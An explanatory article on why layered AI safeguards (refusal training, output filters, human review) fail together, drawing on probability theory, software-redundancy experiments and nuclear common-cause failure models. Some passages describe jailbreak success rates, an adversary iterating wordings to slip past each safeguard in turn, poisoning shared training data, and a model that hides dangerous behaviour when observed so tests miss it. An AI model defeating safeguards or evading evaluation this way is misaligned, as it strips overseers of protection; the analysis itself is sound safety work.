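# Judging whether an AI safeguard will fail once the earlier ones have failed

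## What does it mean to ask whether a safeguard works after the earlier ones have failed?

An AI safeguard is any measure developers take to stop an AI system from causing or enabling harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Every known safeguard fails some of the time, so the developers of the most capable systems use several in sequence, so that serious harm follows only if all of them fail on the same occasion. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth, and nuclear plants relied on it long before AI developers did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describe its spread among AI companies and give the usual reason for it, which is that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed.

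How much protection a chain of safeguards gives depends on how often the second fails when the first has already failed, and how often the third fails when the first two have. Those cases are rarely typical, so a safeguard that fails one time in ten overall may fail one time in two in them.

### A chain of three safeguards

Suppose a user asks a company's public chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining such requests, so it usually refuses. If it answers anyway, an output filter, a separate program (usually another AI model), scans the text as it appears and blocks it if it is harmful. The last safeguard is human review of flagged accounts. Software flags an account if it finds suspicious patterns across the user's conversations, and an employee examines the account and can suspend it, ideally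 before the user has collected enough information to act on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's July 2026 models, describes a real chain of this shape. OpenAI trains the models to refuse. A fast classifier then picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which blocks high-risk answers. Accounts that cross a risk threshold get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* likewise pairs real-time classifiers with human review. Actual chains have more than three parts, though three are enough for the arithmetic. For example, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also covers filtering training data and controlling who gets access.

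### Ordinary, conditional and joint failure

For each harmful request, F1 is the event that refusal training fails, F2 is the event that the output filter fails, and F3 is the event that human review fails. Because there is no harmful answer to filter when the model refuses, F2 means that the filter would let a harmful answer to the request through if one reached it.

The ordinary failure probability of the filter, P(F2), is its failure rate averaged over all the harmful requests it is meant to handle. Statisticians call this the marginal probability. The conditional failure probability, P(F2 | F1), is its failure rate among only those requests on which refusal training has failed. For human review the corresponding figure is P(F3 | F1 and F2), since two safeguards come before it. The joint failure probability, P(F1 and F2 and F3), is the probability that everything fails on the same request,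 and it is the one that matters for harm. The chain rule of probability connects them:

P(F1 and F2 and F3) = P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) × P(F3 | F1 and F2)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(F2 | F1) is P(F1 and F2) divided by P(F1), so multiplying it by P(F1) gives P(F1 and F2). Multiplying that by P(F3 | F1 and F2) gives P(F1 and F2 and F3) in the same way. The rule holds for any chain of safeguards, however they are related.

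Multiplying the three ordinary probabilities instead is correct if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the failure of the earlier ones doesn't change the probability that the next one fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this condition and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

An invented example shows how far off the shortcut can be. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests arrive and each safeguard has an ordinary failure probability of 10%. If the failures are independent, refusal training fails on 1,000 requests, the filter misses 100 of those, and human review misses 10 of those 100, so the joint failure probability is 0.1%.

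Now suppose that 8,000 of the requests are plain and 2,000 are disguised, and that each safeguard fails on 5% of the plain ones and 30% of the disguised ones. Each safeguard still has an ordinary failure probability of 10%, because it would fail on 400 plain requests and 600 disguised ones if given all 10,000. Suppose also that the safeguards fail independently among requests of the same kind. The requests then move down the chain as follows.

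| Safeguard | Plain requests reaching it | Disguised requests reaching it | Failures | Failure probability here | Ordinary failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 + 600 = 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Output filter | 400 | 600 | 20 + 180 = 200 | 20% | 10% |
| Human review | 20 | 180 | 1 + 54 = 55 | 27.5% | 10% |

Harm follows on 55 requests, compared with the 10 calculated with the shortcut. The chain rule gives the correct rate, 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.275 = 0.0055. Testing each safeguard separately on the full set of requests would not have revealed the problem.

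In measurements on real safeguards, failures are sometimes nearly independent and sometimes strongly correlated. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested programs that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out, using 560 actions that ought to be blocked. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and an AI judge missed 10.5%. If these failures were independent, both checks would miss 1.4% of the actions, and they actually both missed 1.3%. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. Since one judge alone missed about 59, the probability that the second judge failed when the first had failed was close to one half. Nobody in this test adapted their attacks to the checks, so the results apply to that collection of actions and provide little evidence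 about how the checks would perform against a determined attacker.

The gap between independent and correlated failures grows with the number of safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all the safeguards fail whenever one does, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. A single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would then be better than the ten. If instead the first safeguard fails one time in ten and each later one fails half the time when all those before it have failed, all ten fail together about one time in 5,000, some two million times as often as under independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls independence "the resource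 that defence in depth spends", and in this example the safeguards could lose most of it while each one's own test score stayed the same.

Even a safeguard's ordinary failure probability depends on the mix of occasions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its July models, passed 99.8% of one set of artificial cybersecurity prompts and 98.1% of a set drawn from real use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the same model refused only 59% of requests in a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal training. Its refusals therefore fail on 0.2%, 1.9% or 41% of cybersecurity requests, depending on who is asking and how.

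### Event trees and Swiss cheese

Risk analysts usually draw a chain of safeguards as an event tree. The tree starts from an initiating event, here the arrival of a harmful request, and splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. The probability on each branch is conditional on everything that happened earlier on its path, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of its end point. The table above follows the path on which every safeguard fails. Nuclear risk analysts combine event trees with fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. An analyst using an event tree can still take the shortcut of writing an ordinary probability on a branch that calls for a conditional one, and the tree will look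 the same.

The other common picture comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in Reason's metaphor the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. Taken literally, and if each slice's holes move separately, the metaphor describes defences that fail independently. Perfectly correlated failures would look like a single hole drilled through the whole block. Bengio and colleagues apply the picture to AI, with slices for training, deployment, monitoring after release and society's ability to absorb harm.

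### A failed safeguard and an absent one

A request can get past refusal training because the training fails or because the operator has switched that safeguard off, say by serving a version of the model without it. The output filter is the next safeguard either way, but its probability of failing is not the same in both cases.

An observed failure is evidence about the request. In the example with 10,000 requests, one in five is disguised. Among the 1,000 on which refusal training fails, 600 are disguised, so an operator who learns of such a failure should raise the probability that the request is disguised from 20% to 60%. The probability that the filter fails then rises from 10% to 20%. If the operator instead switches refusal training off for everybody, all 10,000 requests reach the filter, and it misses 400 plain ones and 600 disguised ones, or 10% of the total. The filter is the same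 in both cases, and its failure rate differs only because it receives a different mix of requests.

The chain rule requires the first figure, 20%. An expert told to assume there is no refusal training would be correct to answer 10%, but an analyst who used that answer in the chain would underestimate the risk. The figure with refusal training switched off is useful for deciding whether to keep that safeguard. Without refusal training, 200 of the 10,000 requests would get past both the filter and human review, compared with 55 with it. Refusal training therefore cuts harm by a factor of a little under four, less than the factor of ten one might expect from a safeguard that stops nine requests in ten.

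That comparison depends on two assumptions. The first is that the safeguard was switched off for a reason unrelated to the request. If an intruder disabled it, the fact that it is off is strong evidence about the kind of request to expect. The second is that the remaining safeguards work as before, which could easily be false of human reviewers who suddenly had 1,000 dangerous conversations to deal with instead of 200.

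Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access during that time. To estimate how often the model's own refusals failed on those exchanges, one would use the ordinary failure rate for that group of people, because the classifiers' absence is not evidence about what any one of them typed. If the classifiers had been running and had let a dangerous exchange through, that would be a reason to think the exchange was unusually hard to catch, and to trust the model's refusals less on it.

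### Why anyone asks experts

The best evidence for a safeguard's conditional failure probability would be cases where the earlier safeguards had failed, but each additional earlier safeguard makes such cases rarer. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in a hundred, then on average only one of 10,000 harmful test requests will get past the first two and test the third. All three will fail together about once in a million requests.

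Published test scores do not measure how often a safeguard fails once the earlier ones have failed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 5.7% of requests for the most dangerous biological help, and that the monitoring system behind it missed 5.2% of high-risk biological material. Multiplying these rates gives 0.3%, but that may not be how often both safeguards fail together, because the scores come from separate test sets and neither measures how often the monitor misses answers the model should have refused to give. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards", which is a sensible aim, but these two scores cannot show how far it succeeded.

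The same document gives something close to a conditional figure for one attack. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks found one that let the model complete 83% of a set of hacking tasks when the blocking system was off. With blocking on, the attack at first succeeded on 10%, so blocking failed on roughly one in eight of the tasks that the attack would otherwise have completed. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and the attack's success rate fell to zero, so the one-in-eight figure no longer described the system. The figure would not have carried over to other attacks either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found working jailbreaks in every round of its own testing and expected more to turn up.

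Bengio and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence on how safeguards perform in the real world partly to how quickly developers build and release models, which leaves little chance to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically. By the time a safeguard has a track record, it and the model have usually changed.

Google DeepMind argues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that, for severe risks, "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding what to do about them. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it had to judge whether the model's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm far enough. That judgement is partly about whether the safeguards would fail together, even if no one puts a number on it. Regulators want such judgements in writing, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls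 for risk estimates, which may be numbers or categories such as "moderate" and "critical". According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have begun to look for ways to estimate the remaining risk from safeguard tests, taking into account how the safeguards work in combination.

Where data are lacking, probabilities have to come from the judgement of people who know the systems and the attackers. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting these probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues think it may be necessary for rare and severe AI risks, and they say researchers have barely explored how it should be used and what its limits are.

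## Why does one safeguard's failure make the next more likely to fail?

An expert estimating a safeguard's conditional failure probability has to decide how far it differs from the ordinary failure probability, which depends on what connects the failures. There are four main connections. Safeguards can share a cause of failure, an early safeguard can let through mainly the hard cases, a later safeguard can rely on an earlier one to do its job, and an adversary can search for something that defeats them all. Several of these are usually present at once, but they need different remedies.

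### Four mechanisms

A shared cause is a flaw or event that weakens several safeguards at once. Suppose a company writes one policy document listing the laboratory procedures its chatbot must not explain, and uses it to train both the model's refusals and the output filter. If the document omits a dangerous procedure, the model will explain it and the filter will pass the explanation. Risk analysts call this a common-cause failure, and nuclear engineers use a number called a beta factor to estimate how much of it to expect. In *SAGE*, which proposes a safeguard architecture for generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) warns that safeguards fail together when they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. Buying the filter from another company removes only some of this overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that models from different vendors typically learn from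 overlapping public data, so they can have the same gaps even if their safety training differs.

Safeguards with nothing in common can still fail together because some requests are harder to catch than others, as with the plain and disguised ones in the earlier example. Refusal training stops most of the crude requests, so a large share of those that reach the filter are vague, split into innocent-looking steps or disguised as fiction. Almost any checker would struggle with these. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the same effect in computer programs: if one program fails on an unknown input, "it is probably a difficult demand", so a second program is more likely to fail too. Building the filter from different data helps less here than it does against a shared cause of failure, because much of the difficulty lies in the request itself.

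Direct dependence arises when a safeguard needs an earlier one to work. If human reviewers see only the conversations that the output filter has flagged, a conversation the filter misses never reaches them. The conditional failure probability of human review is then 1, however good the reviewers are, so the three safeguards in the diagram amount to two. Eslamimehr's design has a milder form of this dependence. It sends a case to internal review when the automated risk estimate is uncertain or when the two safest responses look about equally risky, so a confident but wrong estimate would normally trigger no review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is also no longer an independent check on it.

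Direct dependence is easier to recognise if we imagine the filter switched off for everybody. Reviewers who rely on its flags would see nothing, but reviewers whose failures are linked to the filter's only by a shared cause or by hard requests would fail as often as usual.

An adversary can make safeguards fail together even when their failures are independent on ordinary traffic. If three safeguards each fail independently on 10% of requests, all three fail on one request in 1,000. A user who submits 1,000 different versions of a request then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the user can tell which safeguard stopped each attempt, they can find a wording that gets past the first in about ten tries, keep it, and work on the next. Getting past all three this way takes about 30 tries, provided each trick still works once the others are added. Suspending accounts helps mainly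 by limiting the number of tries.

Eslamimehr's threat model includes a user who adapts in this way, varying prompts and sessions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that an attacker can target several safeguards at once through anything they share. For example, an attacker who plants corrupted text in public training data may weaken both the model and the filter that checks it.

### A hidden condition in numbers

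Suppose that one harmful request in five is in a language that barely appears in the training data of the model and the filter, and that few of the human reviewers read. Nobody records the language, so it is a hidden condition. Each of the three safeguards fails with probability 0.9 on these requests and 0.1 on all others. For requests in the same group, the failures are independent. The ordinary failure probability of each safeguard is

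0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If 10,000 harmful requests arrive, they move down the chain as follows.

| Safeguards that have failed | Requests with the condition | Requests without it | Total | Share with the condition | Probability that the next safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 0.26 |
| Refusal training | 1,800 | 800 | 2,600 | 69% | 0.65 |
| Refusal training and filter | 1,620 | 80 | 1,700 | 95% | 0.86 |
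| All three | 1,458 | 8 | 1,466 | 99% | 0.90 |

The filter's conditional failure probability, P(F2 | F1), is 1,700 divided by 2,600, or about 0.65. For human review, P(F3 | F1 and F2) is 1,466 divided by 1,700, or about 0.86. The probability that all three safeguards fail is therefore about 0.147. Multiplying the three ordinary probabilities gives 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.018, which is too low by a factor of eight. As with the disguised requests, each failure makes it more likely that the request is one of the difficult fifth.

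A more careful analyst might still go wrong by considering only the latest failure. The filter fails with probability 0.65 after refusal training has failed, so the analyst might use 0.65 again for human review after the filter has failed. That gives 0.26 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.111, which is still a quarter too low because two failures are stronger evidence of the hidden condition than one. The shortcut would be correct if, once the analyst knew whether the filter had failed, the failure of refusal training gave no further information about human review. That can happen when the reviewers' success depends only on the filter, but it doesn't happen here.

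Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps little. A fourth safeguard would fail on 90% of the requests that reached it. Ten safeguards would all fail on about 7% of harmful requests, whereas multiplying their individual failure probabilities gives about one in 700,000.

Eslamimehr proves a related limit. Let γ be the probability of an event that may disable every safeguard, and suppose that without the event the safeguards fail independently with probabilities ε1, ε2 and so on. Then

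P(all fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε1 × ε2 × … × εn

The right-hand side never falls below γ, however many safeguards the developer adds. In the example it equals 0.2008, while the actual joint failure probability is 0.147. The bound is higher because it covers the worst case, where the event is certain to defeat every safeguard. To justify a lower figure, a developer has to make the event rarer or show that some safeguard still works when it happens.

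### Varying difficulty and deliberate differences

The general result behind this example comes from software reliability. Engineers who wanted very dependable software for aircraft and nuclear plants had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working separately does not make the failures independent.

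Their argument starts from the difficulty of each input. For an input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on x. If two programs come from that population at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x) squared. Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the mean difficulty, which is also the ordinary failure probability of a program, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. The squared mean is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, so the assumption of independence understates the probability of joint failure unless every input is equally difficult. Dividing by E[θ] gives the conditional failure probability:

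P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

In the rare-language example, difficulty is 0.9 for a fifth of the requests and 0.1 for the rest, so the mean is 0.26 and the variance is 0.1024. The probability that the first two safeguards both fail is 0.0676 + 0.1024 = 0.17. The probability that the second fails given that the first has failed is 0.26 + 0.1024/0.26, which is again about 0.65.

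The problem remains even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee assume a distribution of difficulty in which 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A second program would then fail on about 3% of the inputs where the first fails, roughly 145 times its ordinary rate. Keeping the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 under this model. Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate the distribution, so these numbers only illustrate how large the effect could be.

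The formula also describes an average over pairs of programs chosen at random, and a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring θ(x) for a new system would require many independently developed versions of it. An AI company has only one or two output filters, so it can't measure θ(x) this way. It can use the result to determine the direction of its error if it assumes independence, but it has to judge or measure the size of the error some other way.

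Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

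Suppose the developer in the example replaces the filter with one that first translates every answer into English. The new filter fails on only 10% of the requests in the rare language, but errors from the extra step make it fail on 30% of the rest. Its ordinary failure probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26, the same as before, so testing the filter on its own would show no improvement. Refusal training and the new filter both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.042, compared with 0.068 under independence and 0.17 with the old filter. The conditional failure probability therefore falls from 0.65 to 0.16.

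Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from experimental data and found a positive one in a realistic programming experiment and a negative one in a rather contrived case. Littlewood and colleagues are more confident in the weaker claim that, if two methods are equally reliable, using both should on average do better than using one of them twice. If the methods aren't equally reliable, combining a strong safeguard with a weak but very different one can work less well than using the strong method twice.

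*Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies the covariance formula to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. It proposes measuring the dependence by dividing the checker's miss rate on flaws the writer introduced by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The corresponding ratio for the original filter in the example is 0.65 divided by 0.26, or 2.5.

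### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students in advanced computing classes at both universities the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with one another, and they emailed their questions to the organisers. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random cases. The sets differed so that this screening would not remove the same mistakes from every program.

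The result was 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran them on one million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed on two of these cases.

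One pair of programs shows how much a conditional failure probability can differ from an unconditional one. An Irvine program failed on 936 of the million cases, or less than 0.1%. A Virginia program failed on 323 cases. The Irvine program also failed on all 323, so its probability of failing, given that the Virginia program had failed, was 100%.

The programmers had often made mistakes in the same parts of the geometry. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one of them checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

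Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They objected that the task was small, that students had written the programs as coursework with too little testing, and that Knight and Leveson had not followed the disciplined process the method requires. In Avizienis's *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), that process includes diversity requirements and rules for isolating the teams. The critics also cited a UCLA study that removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them and found only one pair of identical faults.

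Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test. A voting system can fail when several programs fail on the same input, and in their data this had happened because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. They could find no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether programs failed independently. Meanwhile, a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had analysed 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

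The reply is convincing on Knight and Leveson's only claim, that the programs did not fail independently on the problem they set. The objection about size is stronger, and their original paper had already limited the result to small pieces of larger systems. Redundancy still helped in the experiment, lowering the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three that voted.

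*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200-case screening. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Several agents, in all three languages, calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 problems, where voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability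 gain that independent failures would have allowed.

About half of the faults in the students' programs involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes and miss the misconceptions that many programmers share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this as a trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

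The same thing could happen to AI safeguards. In the rare-language example, suppose developers test in common languages and cut each safeguard's failure probability on requests in those languages from 0.1 to 0.01. Each safeguard's ordinary failure probability falls from 0.26 to 0.19, but the filter's conditional failure probability rises from 0.65 to 0.86. Every safeguard scores better on tests, yet the joint failure probability barely falls, from 0.147 to 0.146.

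### An expert's uncertainty about a shared cause

So far the hidden condition has varied from one request to the next, but it can also be a fixed fact that the expert doesn't know. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's AI model can tell when it is being observed and hide dangerous behaviour. If it can, the expert thinks each of three safeguards against that behaviour has a 90% chance of failing, and if it can't, a 10% chance. In either case, the expert expects the safeguards to fail independently of one another.

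The expert's probabilities are then the same as in the example of the rare language. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.26, and all three fail together with probability 0.147. If the expert reports 0.26 three times and an analyst multiplies the answers, the result is 0.018, which contradicts the expert's own beliefs. The expert is right that the failures are independent given the facts about the model, but those facts are uncertain, and one safeguard's failure is evidence about them.

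Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the arithmetic with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin has a 50% chance of tails, but the chance that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, not 0.25. For a single toss of the pair, these probabilities are the same whether someone picks the condition just before the toss or fixed it long ago and kept it secret.

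Over many requests, it does matter whether the condition varies or is fixed. If it varies from request to request, about 15% of dangerous requests get past all three safeguards, year after year. If it is a fixed fact about the model, the long-run rate is either 73% or 0.1%, and the expert's 14.7% is a weighted average of the two. A few tests could often show which rate applies, since a safeguard that fails nine times in ten will soon fail a test. But tests would not help with this particular doubt, because a model that hides its behaviour under observation would pass them too.

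## How do nuclear engineers put numbers on defences failing together?

A nuclear plant that loses power from the grid relies on emergency diesel generators to run the pumps that cool its reactor. Plants have more than one generator, but analysts do not assume that the generators fail independently. They count past equipment failures and work out what share affected several components at once. Errors by people in the control room are much harder to count, so analysts use formulas that raise the probability of a second error after a first.

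### The beta factor

The beta-factor model divides a component's failure probability, Q, into two parts. One part comes from causes that affect the component alone, and the other from causes it shares with the rest of its group. The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction:

Q = (1 − β) × Q + β × Q

Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, each with a failure probability of 0.001, and β is 0.1. A shared cause then fails both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Each pump also fails on its own with probability 0.0009, and both do so with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. The joint failure probability is therefore about 0.0001. Treating the pumps as independent would give 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, which is about 100 times too low.

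Dividing the joint probability by 0.001 gives the probability that the second pump fails when the first has failed, which is 0.1008. For reliable components, then, β is almost equal to the conditional failure probability. Fixing the causes peculiar to each pump also does little to prevent the pumps from failing together. If better maintenance halved the failures from those causes, each pump would fail with probability 0.00055, but both would still fail together with probability of about 0.0001.

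The model becomes crude with three pumps, because it allows only for one pump failing alone or all three failing together. It gives all three failing a probability of 0.0001, the same as for two pumps, so the third would add no protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for judging how serious an incident was, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), still describes the beta factor as useful where information is scarce. Plant owners now mostly use a model with more parameters.

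### A chain of Greek letters

The Multiple Greek Letter model adds one parameter for each further component. For three pumps, β is the probability that the cause of one pump's failure also fails at least one of the others. A second parameter, γ, is the probability that a cause that has failed at least two pumps fails the third as well. The probability that a shared cause fails all three is

Q3 = Q × β × γ

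This is the chain rule again, with one ordinary probability multiplied by two conditional ones. If β is 0.1 and γ is 0.5, all three pumps fail with probability 0.00005. That is half the beta-factor answer, and 50,000 times the one-in-a-billion probability if the pumps failed independently.

β covers causes shared with *either* of the other two pumps, so β and γ are not quite the conditional failure probabilities of particular pumps. In the example, the probability that a given pair fails and the third pump survives is ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000025. If we ignore independent failures that happen to coincide, the second pump fails 7.5% of the time when the first has failed, and the third fails two-thirds of the time when the first two have. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.075 and by two-thirds gives 0.00005 again. Using β and γ as the conditional failure probabilities of the second and third pumps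 would give the same total, but both conditional probabilities would be wrong.

### Alpha factors

Plants report failure events, and it is hard to get β and γ directly from such reports. The alpha-factor model starts from the events themselves. In a group of m components, let nk be the number of events in which exactly k of them failed through the same cause. Then

αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + … + nm)

If 100 recorded events in groups of three consist of 97 single failures, two double failures and one triple failure, α1 is 0.97, α2 is 0.02 and α3 is 0.01. The probability that a shared cause fails one particular set of k components is

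Qk = αk × Q / C(m − 1, k − 1)

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of different sets of k that include any given component. In a group of three, each component belongs to two pairs and one triple, so Q2 is half of α2 × Q, and Q3 is α3 × Q. This version assumes that staff test the components at staggered times. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, notes that the guidelines treat components tested together separately.

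The model became standard because analysts can calculate its parameters from counts. O'Connor and Mosleh point out in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* that the NRC also supported it with a database and software. Analysts who prefer the Greek letters now usually derive them from published alpha factors.

The NRC handbook works through an example with three diesel generators, any one of which is enough. Each fails to keep running with probability 0.0268, and the alpha factors are 0.986, 0.011 and 0.0035. The probability that all three fail from separate faults is 0.000018, and the probability that they all fail through combinations that include a shared cause is 0.000105.

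These figures also imply a conditional failure probability for each generator. The first fails 2.7% of the time, the second 3.5% of the time when the first has failed, and the third 13% of the time when both others have failed. The jump comes at the third generator because a single failure is usually isolated, while two failures make a shared cause much more likely, as in the example of the rare language.

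### Where the parameters come from

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) maintains the database for the NRC. Its staff read the failure reports that plants submit and decide which events count as common-cause failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives four conditions. Two or more components in the same system at the same plant must fail or degrade. This must happen close enough together in time to put the system's task in doubt. The failures must have a single shared cause and some link through which it could spread. The cause must not be the failure of outside equipment, such as a power supply, which analysts model separately.

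Many types of component have few shared failures on record, or none. INL therefore starts from a generic prior, a probability distribution based on all types together, and updates it with the counts for the type in question. For a group of two, the current prior has the weight of about 22.9 failure events, of which 0.47 are shared, so α2 starts at 0.0205. The records for one kind of turbine-driven pump contained 61.7 single failures to run (doubtful cases count as fractions) and no shared ones. The estimate for that pump is therefore

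0.47 / (22.9 + 61.7) = 0.0055

Only five US reactors of the relevant type have more than one turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, and from 2006 to 2020 these pumps had no recorded failures to start, single or shared. Their α2 therefore stays at 0.0205, a number derived entirely from data on other equipment.

The choice of prior therefore matters a lot. The previous generic prior, based on earlier data, put α2 at 0.041, twice the current value. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that INL has also calculated separate priors for five classes of component. Those for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% below the generic one, and those for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher. The NRC handbook already recommends the resulting estimates wherever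 common-cause failure contributes much to the risk. INL planned to adopt the new priors in its 2026 update, which uses data from 2011 to 2025.

INL also has fewer events to count over time. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year, but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, or about three a year. The whole group failed completely in just two of those 13. Ma and colleagues expect meaningful estimates to become harder to produce and think a new method may be necessary.

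Engineers without failure records can score the design instead. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist with items such as whether redundant channels are physically separate, use different technology and have different people maintaining them. A table converts the score into a beta factor, typically between 0.5% and 10%. This is still expert judgement, but the experts made it once, when they wrote the checklist, and every user relies on it.

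Engineers also have to decide which components belong in the same group. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* warns that components from different manufacturers may still share a design. The NRC normally groups components only if they do the same job in the same system and are similar enough to use the same failure data. This excludes some components that can fail together. In 1998, pump packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, although the plant used two kinds of pump to avoid such joint failures. The NRC accepts that leaving out these cases may understate the risk, but considers the data too sparse to model them.

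### Revising the numbers after a failure

If one of the three generators in the handbook's example breaks down, the analyst sets its failure probability to 1 and recalculates every shared-failure term that includes it. The common-cause contribution to losing all three then rises from 0.000105 to 0.0039, a factor of 37. If the generator is instead out for planned maintenance, the contribution rises only to 0.00025. Both cases leave the plant with two generators, but only the breakdown is evidence about whether those two will also fail. The same difference holds between an AI safeguard that has failed and one that is absent.

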